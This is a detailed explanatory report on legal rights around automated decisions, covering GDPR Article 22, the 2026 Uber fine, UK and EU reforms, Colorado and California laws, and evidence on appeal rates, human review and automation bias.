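The difference between a ban and a right to object matters most to people who never learn that the decision was automated. Suppose only 30 of the 300 refused applicants find out. If Article 22 were a right to object, the lender would face at most 30 objections, and the other 270 refusals would be lawful. Under a ban, all 300 refusals are unlawful if no exception applies, and a regulator can act even if no applicant complains.

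The ban does much less for the 270 if the lender can rely on the contract exception. The refusals are then lawful as long as the lender provides the safeguards, and only the 30 who know about the software are likely to ask for a review. To make more people aware, the GDPR requires organisations to tell them about automated decisions and the logic behind them, but this helps only if the organisation complies and people read what it sends them.

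### The 2026 Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under the ban in Article 22.

The case began in France when 171 drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator on their behalf (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

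The authority examined events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and had closed accounts permanently when low ratings persisted. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, the software flagged some drivers, for example, for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and others for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A driver might have an innocent explanation for either, such as a closed road that forced a detour, but the suspension stopped the driver's income before anyone could hear it.

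The authority concluded that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Drivers who do not know that software is making the decisions can hardly object, so a right to object would have given them little protection. Because the law banned these decisions, the authority did not have to show that any driver had asked for human review. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A review offered after a driver had lost access to the app would not have met that standard.

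The GDPR caps fines for breaches of this kind at 4% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. Rijo calculates that the fine was about 46% of that, or 1.85% of turnover. The published summary does not show how much of the fine was for each of the two findings. Stanciuc reports that only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion.

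Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It told reporters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, a claim its records ought to settle. It also said that the suspensions were usually brief. That bears on whether their effects were significant enough for the law to cover them, because the European regulators treat a lasting effect as a sign of significance. The argument looks weak for full-time drivers, who may need each week's income to pay the rent, but a court might give it some weight if many of the suspensions lasted only an hour or two.

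Uber has stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary dated 8 October, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The drivers receive none of the fine and would have to claim compensation separately.

### Britain's move from a ban to permission

Since 5 February 2026, a British organisation has needed only an ordinary lawful basis for using the data to let software make a significant decision alone. Previously, it needed a contract, a statute or explicit consent. The basis can now be the organisation's own "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its purposes against the effect on the person. It cannot be one of the new "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, which require no such weighing. The tighter rule for sensitive data remains.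 Organisations that let software decide must provide safeguards, including human intervention for people who ask for it.

The change makes little difference to a lender that could already rely on the contract exception. It matters much more to credit agencies and companies that screen tenants for landlords, because they often have no contract with the people they assess. Ride-hailing companies in Britain also benefit, because under data protection law they can now let software suspend a driver first and offer a human review afterwards, the order Verdier objected to.

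In 2021, a government taskforce of three Conservative MPs recommended abolishing Article 22 because they thought it made automated decisions costly and impractical. The government consulted on the proposal and dropped it after most respondents opposed it. It chose instead to keep the safeguards and relax the restrictions on when organisations could automate decisions. The Labour government that passed the 2025 Act took much the same approach, arguing that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation.

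There is a reasonable case for allowing automated decisions and letting people object afterwards. Requiring a person to approve every decision in advance is slow, and it achieves very little if that person is a clerk with 20 seconds per file. A lender could spend the same money on thorough reviews for applicants who think it has made a mistake. Lenders will automate anyway, so allowing it also avoids arguments about whether automation is "necessary".

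Campaign groups including Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch objected that the change shifts the burden onto individuals. A review on request helps people who know that software made the decision, have time to argue and are not afraid of annoying their employer. The government can reply that the safeguards include telling people about the decision, so an organisation that doesn't tell them is breaking the law. But someone has to notice the breach, and the people who weren't told are badly placed to do so.

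Evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights supports the campaigners on this point. In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them and their rights. Its witnesses described AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, and did not accept that this would have to hold back economic growth. Like the old Article 22, such a ban would protect people who never complained.

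### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them if one of the three exceptions applies. It also wanted the contract exception to apply even if a human could have made the same decision.

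EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, objected that the new wording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The change may matter less than it sounds, because "you may not do this unless" and "you may do this only if" allow the same things. The Commission's version would also have ruled out the old argument that people have to object to be protected. The change still carries some risk, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

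The change to the contract exception is more important. The lender with 1,000 applications a month could no longer fail the test merely because two or three loan officers could do the work, although it would presumably still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. EDRi expected the change to widen organisations' discretion significantly.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, began revising the proposal early in 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but still includes the looser test of necessity in a recital (a paragraph of the law's preamble). Under that recital, an organisation relying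 on the contract exception does not have to show that *only* software could make the decision. The same point appears in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft dated 21 May.

A recital cannot override the article it explains, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear here. The compromise could therefore give lenders most of what the Commission had offered them while leaving the prohibition in place.

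Another part of the package affects whether people find out about automated decisions. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse people's requests for their personal data if the requests were made for purposes other than protecting that data. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. Turki also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the package would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU. The Council's May draft is less severe because the organisation would have to show that the person had an abusive intention. An employer could still try to portray a worker who was gathering evidence for a lawsuit as abusive, and a delay might be enough to discourage the worker.

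The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start once it does. In June, a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The EU has already amended its AI Act through a separate law, which did not change Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. As of December 2026, the wording of Article 22 is the same as it was in 2018.

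## What happens when someone asks for a human review

Suppose the borrower lives in an EU country and is one of the 300 applicants whom the lender's software refused without the clerk. Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles her to human intervention if the lender relied on the contract or consent exception. She can also ask for a review under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human had a real part in the decision. The 118 people whom the clerk refused after 20 seconds can therefore ask for a review too, provided their country has put the directive into national law.

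### Finding out that software decided

The borrower gets an email saying that her application did not meet the lender's criteria. The GDPR requires the lender to give her information about automated decisions, but this was probably in a privacy notice she clicked past. The regulation does not expressly require the refusal itself to mention that the decision was automated.

Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender that refuses someone must tell her if it used automated processing to assess her, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. From 1 January 2027, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an organisation that turns someone down will have 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain what part the software played. In Britain, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations to give people information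 about solely automated decisions, but sets no deadline.

All these duties depend on organisations classifying their own systems correctly. A British lender that thinks its clerk's 20 seconds counted as meaningful human involvement will tell the 118 nothing under Article 22C. Colorado's threshold is lower, because software counts if its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. But the state exempts tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review. If such a tool leaves a good repayment record out of its summary, the applicant may never learn that software was involved.

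### Getting an explanation

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had used software to rate her creditworthiness as too low.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company claimed that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and had sent her a score that, strangely, suggested her credit was very good.

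In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act. The city thought the company had done its duty, although the company had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked an expert what she needed to know. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list a year's worth of scores calculated under the same rule, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

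On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held more narrowly that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot simply send a formula or refuse to explain because its software is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent her, the company also had to explain why.

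The court said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). The borrower should therefore get her explanation before she has to argue her case to the reviewer.

The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This is an improvement because the company no longer decides whether its own claim is valid, but it also makes the process slower. CK won a final ruling in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

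Colorado is more generous to companies. A lender there can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the applicant that it is withholding something, and it does not have to show the secrets to anyone else first.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which the 118 could also use, gives a right to an explanation but not to a review. It covers people who think a significant decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, so lenders may not have to explain decisions under Article 86 before then.

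### Why an explanation may not be enough

Suppose the lender tells the borrower that it would have approved her loan if her income had been €3,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to the one the court suggested for CK. It could help her get a loan next year, but it is much less useful if she thinks the lender should have approved her this year, because it doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake.

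*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* develops this argument mathematically. It starts from the lender's own policy, which might be to approve anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. The lender cannot observe that chance, so its software estimates it. If the software estimates the borrower's chance at 86%, but 93% of people with her true characteristics would repay, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

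An explanation can reveal a suspicious pattern. The borrower might discover that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved her chances. The paper proves that even if her suspicion is sound, she can conclude only that the software is wrong about somebody similar to her. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, so the lender can concede the point and still stand by its decision. Some patterns that look odd are also justified. A lender may approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

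The paper recommends looking for other evidence. The simplest is a factual error, such as a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the software would have approved the borrower with the correct data, the lender has to reverse its decision or admit it doesn't trust its own software. To find out whether it would have approved her, the borrower would need to see her data and have some way to run the corrected version through the software.

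She might also have relevant information that the software didn't collect, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender has no formula for weighing it, so a person has to judge how much it matters. Human reviewers seem most useful in cases like this.

The paper's last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but treat some individuals differently. Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and four would approve the borrower while six would refuse her. Whichever decision is right, at least four of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

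The 40% is only the risk in picking a model at random, before anyone knows what it decided. The lender could reply that most of the models agree with its refusal. The disagreement among the models does not show that she should have the loan, but it is a good reason for someone to look closely at her case.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) see more value in counterfactual explanations when the complaint is discrimination. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else about him unchanged, he has good grounds to challenge the rejection. But the company may not tell him this. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the company can choose a harmless one, such as that he would have got an interview with another year's experience.

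Checking for discrimination also takes many explanations. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman who isn't white even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference, so someone has to test changing both together as well. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven possible changes to test, and with six there are 63. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of changes on the model themselves.

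*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* also argues that people should have this kind of access, and that the GDPR may already entitle them to it. The claim about the GDPR seems optimistic after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, in which the court accepted a fairly simple explanation as sufficient.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Huang and Grote ask what evidence should be enough to start a review, while the other paper covers what evidence should be enough to overturn a decision, and leaves discrimination aside. Under Article 22(3), the borrower can start a review without evidence, but she needs it to persuade the reviewer.

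### Making the request

The GDPR does not prescribe a form for the request or a deadline for making it, and the lender normally cannot charge for it. The lender has a month to tell her what it has done, and can take two more if the request is complex. The refusal stands in the meantime, and three months is a long time for someone who needs a car to start a new job. The Consumer Credit Directive sets no deadline for the review.

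Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, people who work through apps such as Uber can ask the company to review a decision that software made or supported. The company has two weeks to reply in writing with its reasons. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The borrower may not know whom to ask. If the lender bought her score from an agency, under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself can count as an automated decision for which the agency is responsible. But the agency cannot give her a loan, and the lender may say that it only followed the score. She might have to get the agency to correct the score before asking the lender to reconsider.

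### Who reviews the case, and by what standard

The lender chooses the reviewer under Article 22(3). The European regulators' 2018 guidance says this person should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant. The guidance does not require the reviewer to be independent, so the lender could give the job to the clerk.

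The Platform Work Directive requires companies to provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the reasons for a decision. It also protects employees who oversee automated systems from dismissal or other punishment for doing that work, including for overriding the software. Article 22 does not provide similar protection, which would help reviewers whose managers dislike reversals.

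Colorado defines the reviewer's job in more detail. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, the reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output;
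- not default to that output.

The last requirement directly addresses rubber-stamping, but it would be hard to prove that a reviewer who agreed with the software had done so by default.

None of these laws specifies exactly what the reviewer has to decide. A reviewer might check only that the software ran properly on the data it had, or might also check the data. Or the reviewer could decide the application afresh, using information the software didn't use. The borrower with a signed contract for a better job would probably lose under the first two approaches and might win under the third.

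Lenders can reasonably argue for the narrower approaches. If reviewers can depart from the usual criteria, people who complain may get loans while others with identical finances do not, and a reviewer's own prejudices may affect who succeeds. But Article 22(3) gives people a right to express their point of view, which would be nearly worthless if the reviewer could not act on what they said. The European guidance and Colorado's emphasis on primary evidence also fit better with a fresh decision.

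### What the borrower can win

A reviewer who agrees with the borrower can approve the loan. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the borrower can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and she can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR. The court would mainly consider whether the lender had followed the rules and would not normally decide whether she deserved the loan, so a lender that reviews her case properly can still refuse her.

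Under the Platform Work Directive, a company whose decision infringed a worker's rights has to correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It also has to take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. Article 22 contains no such duty, so a lender could learn from the borrower's complaint that its software misreads court records, approve her loan, and leave the other 299 refusals as they are.

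An applicant in Colorado has a weaker position. She can correct a wrong income figure, but the Colorado General Assembly excluded scores and predictions from the right to correction. She can ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. A lender might argue that reviewing a small loan is not commercially reasonable because an hour of a loan officer's time costs more than the loan would earn. The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying these rights by 1 January 2027, and those rules could settle whether that argument works.

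Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation can't be fixed or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law's start.

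### California's SB 947

By contrast, employees in California will not have to ask for a human. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a similar bill. It applies from 1 July 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) said it would be the first law of its kind in the United States.

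The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it for that decision.

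The act does not define "primarily". Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for being slow, and her manager agrees. If the manager says the software's score was only one consideration, along with a general impression of her work, the employer doesn't have to corroborate the score or tell her about it. *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, noted that the bill Newsom vetoed also drew no clear line between relying "solely" and "primarily" on software.

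The act deals with part of this problem through the burden of proof. Once a legal proceeding establishes that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. As in the Uber drivers' case, the burden falls on the side that has the records, but someone has to bring a proceeding first.

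The corroboration requirement is also weaker than it sounds. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version described an "independent investigation" by the human reviewer, but the final act lets the reviewer use the same data that the software used instead of personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence. In the warehouse, the manager could confirm the result by checking the worker's scanning records and seeing that she had scanned few items. If her scanner was faulty, those records would support the mistaken result. Checking the same data could still catch other errors, such as records that belong to a different employee.

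The employer need not tell the worker about any of this until it tells her its decision. It must then give her a separate written notice saying that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also give her a human contact and say that she can ask for a description of her own data and that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then explain about the scanner, but the act does not require the contact or anyone else to reconsider.

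An employer that breaks the act faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation, about the cost of a one-day investigation by a manager whose time costs $60 an hour. The employer pays only if it is caught. A court can also order the employer to stop, and can award punitive damages and legal fees. But the act provides only for cases brought by the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor. The February version would have let workers sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), but the final act doesn't give them that right.

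It is also unclear how much SB 947 will help people who work through apps. The earlier version covered "deactivation", meaning closing a worker's account. In the final text, the main duties cover only disciplining and dismissing employees, although the word "deactivation" still appears in the clause on the burden of proof. Unionised workers may lose the act's protection if their collective agreement explicitly waives it and protects them from algorithmic management in some other way.

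### The rules side by side

The table sets out the main differences. The two directives work through national laws, so details can vary between member states.

| Law and start date | Who may ask | Deadline | Reviewer's powers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3): 25 May 2018 | People subject to a significant, solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception | One month to respond, or up to three for complex requests | Can change the decision, under regulators' guidance | Data protection authorities and courts |
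| UK GDPR, Article 22C: 5 February 2026 | People subject to a significant, solely automated decision | One month to respond, or up to three for complex requests | "Human intervention", with no further detail in the article | ICO and courts |
| EU Platform Work Directive: national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Platform workers, about decisions that software made or supported | Two weeks to reply | Company must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or pay compensation | National authorities, including data protection authorities, and courts |
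| EU Consumer Credit Directive: 20 November 2026 | Consumers whose credit assessment involved automated processing | None for the review | Reconsiders the assessment and the lending decision | National authorities and dispute bodies |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: originally 2 August 2026, with the high-risk rules it depends on postponed to 2 December 2027 | People who think a significant decision based on certain high-risk AI has harmed them | None | No review, only an explanation | National authorities |
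| Colorado SB 26-189: 1 January 2027 | Consumers, including employees, after an adverse decision that software materially influenced | Notice within 30 days, but none for the review | Can approve, modify or override, where review is commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
| California SB 947: 1 July 2027 | Nobody needs to ask | Human check before the decision, notice to the employee with it | Employer cannot use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

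### Review before or after the decision takes effect

SB 947 requires a human check before a dismissal, while Article 22(3) offers one after a refusal. Like a ban, a check beforehand protects people who would never complain, and it can prevent harm that is hard to undo, such as a missed rent payment.

The drawback of reviewing decisions in advance is that the reviewer usually has only the organisation's side of the story. The warehouse manager does not know about the faulty scanner because nobody has asked the worker. In a review afterwards, the worker can point out the mistake and bring evidence. The organisation can also spend longer on each case. If the lender spent 20 minutes reviewing each of its 300 refusals in advance, it would need 100 hours. If only 30 people asked for a review afterwards, it could spend two hours on each case and need 60 hours in total.

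But those 60 hours would not help people who did not ask for a review. Suppose 30 of the 300 refusals were mistakes, and half of the people wrongly refused requested a review. Even if the reviewers made no errors, 15 mistakes would remain.

Whether a review should come before or after a decision depends on how quickly the decision does harm. A prompt review afterwards may be adequate for someone who wants a loan for a new kitchen, if the lender tells her it is available. It is a poor substitute for a check beforehand when a decision stops someone's income. But a company that suspects a driver of assaulting passengers cannot reasonably leave the account open while it holds a hearing, even though closing it stops the driver's income.

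The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and then to a review on request.

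## How often human reviewers correct a machine's mistakes

Many people with a good case never ask for a review, and reviewers also make mistakes. Some assumed figures illustrate how much each problem matters.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 loan applications, 1,000 of them wrongly under the lender's own policy. Of the people wrongly refused, 10% ask for a review, as do 4% of the 9,000 correctly refused. The reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the correct ones.

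| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by software | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests for review | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Reversals | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| Refusals that stand | 940 | 8,964 | 9,904 |

The reviewers handle 460 cases and correct 60 errors, but they also make 36 new ones by approving people the software had correctly refused. The other 940 wrong refusals stand, 900 because nobody asked for a review and 40 because the reviewer upheld them. The lender's total falls from 1,000 errors to 976.

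### Which figure matters most

The same sum works for any system. If software makes N refusals and a share e of them are wrong, then:

errors left = N × [e × (1 − a × c) + (1 − e) × b × d]

Among people who were wrongly refused, a is the share who ask for a review, and c is the share of those reviews in which the reviewer reverses the refusal. For people who were correctly refused, the corresponding shares are b and d.

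In this example, 10% of wrongly refused applicants ask for a review (a) and reviewers correct 60% of those refusals (c), so review corrects 6% of all wrong refusals (a × c). Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 10%, whereas the existing reviewers would correct 60% if every wrongly refused applicant asked. The number of wrong refusals the lender corrects is therefore limited mainly by how many people ask.

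If the same reviewers examined all 10,000 refusals, they would correct 600 errors but make 900 new ones, raising the total from 1,000 to 1,300. The lender should therefore not necessarily review everything. Reviewers wrongly reverse 10% of the correct refusals they see, which means 36 mistakes if they see 360 but 900 if they see 9,000. Reviewing only on request helps because people who were wrongly refused are more likely to ask, two and a half times as likely in this example.

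Review also looks worse when the software is more accurate. If only 5% of the refusals were wrong, the reviewers would correct 30 errors and introduce 38 new ones. They would correct as many errors as they introduced if 6.25% of the refusals were wrong.

It may be reasonable to accept 38 wrong approvals in order to correct 30 wrong refusals, because the two kinds of error harm different people. A wrongly refused applicant goes without a loan, while the lender bears most of the loss from a wrong approval, although the borrower can also be left with a debt she can't repay. A lender could still use these figures to argue against offering reviews.

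### How many people ask

Some of the best official figures come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people on Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. These plans often require the insurer's approval before treatment, called prior authorization. Insurers use AI to help review requests, but the figures don't separate the denials that involved software from the rest, so they show how people respond to refusals in general.

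KFF, a health policy organisation, analysed government data in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving around 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, which is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials.

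In the lender example, only 4.6% of rejected applicants appeal. Patients may appeal more often because a doctor can do it for them, and loan applicants have nobody to do that.

Even people with a lot at stake usually don't appeal a denial. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It covered 19 companies that insure about 86% of people in Medicare Advantage plans. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, the insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and 95% of those appeals succeeded. So out of every 100 denials, about 17 were reversed and 82 were never appealed.

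Appeal rates also vary widely between companies. In 2024 patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser and 19.9% of those by CVS. KFF does not explain the gap, but the difference suggests that appeal rates depend partly on how a company runs its plans, as well as on how determined its customers are.

### Why high reversal rates don't give the error rate

Insurers reverse 81% of the denials that people appeal, but figures for 2019 show that the share of all denials that are wrong can be much lower. HHS OIG took a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June that year. In its 2022 report, it estimated that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

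People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and their doctors often know which denials are worth appealing. An appeal can also include a document missing from the original request, so the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. The lender's figures show the first effect. Its reviewers reverse 21% of the refusals they see, although the software was wrong only 10% of the time.

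An error rate of 81% would mean that 3.3 million of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were wrong, while a rate of 13% would mean that about 530,000 were. The 13% rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a single week five years earlier.

The health care research firm Advisory Board (2022) reported that insurers had reversed about 3% of the prior authorization denials in a study. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, more than three-quarters of the wrong denials were still in place, leaving many people without care they were entitled to.

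Successful appeals can, however, set a minimum for the number of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees, applies this idea to social media posts that software removes. In its example, a platform removes a million posts and restores 47,000 after appeals, so at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, more than the 3% the platform had said it would tolerate. The error rate would still exceed 3% unless the platform restored over 36% of those posts for some reason other than error. Who chose to appeal doesn't affect this minimum, because any errors among the uncontested removals would only add to the total.

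The minimum may be far below the true error rate. The lender's 96 reversals suggest that at least 1% of its refusals were wrong, but the real figure is 10%, and the 1% includes the 36 reversals that were mistakes. The method also requires the second reviewer to use the same evidence and standard as the first, so it does not work for medical appeals that succeed because of a new document.

Reversal rates may also depend on what reviewers have to gain or lose. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The Medicare figure is not comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests.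 The difference between programs may be because a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely the first time.

Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in its Medicare Advantage plans and 54% in its marketplace plans. The patients and treatments differ, so this doesn't prove that outside review caused the gap. But it is a reason not to treat a low reversal rate as a sign of accurate software.

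### How readily reviewers follow the software

Automation bias would make the lender's reviewers reverse fewer than 60% of wrong refusals. Recent experiments suggest that this bias depends heavily on how much work it takes to disagree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

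Many workplaces make it harder for reviewers to disagree with a machine than to agree with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. Caseworkers officially have the final say, but a participant from a civil society group pointed out that they may be short of time and must write a justification if they depart from the recommendation, which quality assurance staff then check. These demands could discourage caseworkers from overriding the tool, though the study did not measure how often they followed recommendations they disagreed with.

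People can also adopt a machine's biases. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers gave participants simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias, and the participants' choices mirrored that bias.

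The idea that people defer to automation is much older than today's AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites aviation research from 1999 in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was available. In research from 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

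The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and who earned more by working quickly. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

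This is more encouraging for a loan officer who has an hour to look into a complaint than for a clerk who has 20 seconds per file and works in conditions closer to those of the online workers.

All of these experiments need a right answer to compare people's choices with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that real decisions often lack one, especially decisions about fairness, where the law relies more on context and judgment than on a statistical measure. Lending has a similar problem, because if the reviewer upholds a refusal, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

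### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest tests of whether professionals correct biased software. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

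The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals chose without software. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that took both into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

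The warning had little effect. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without software, they had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

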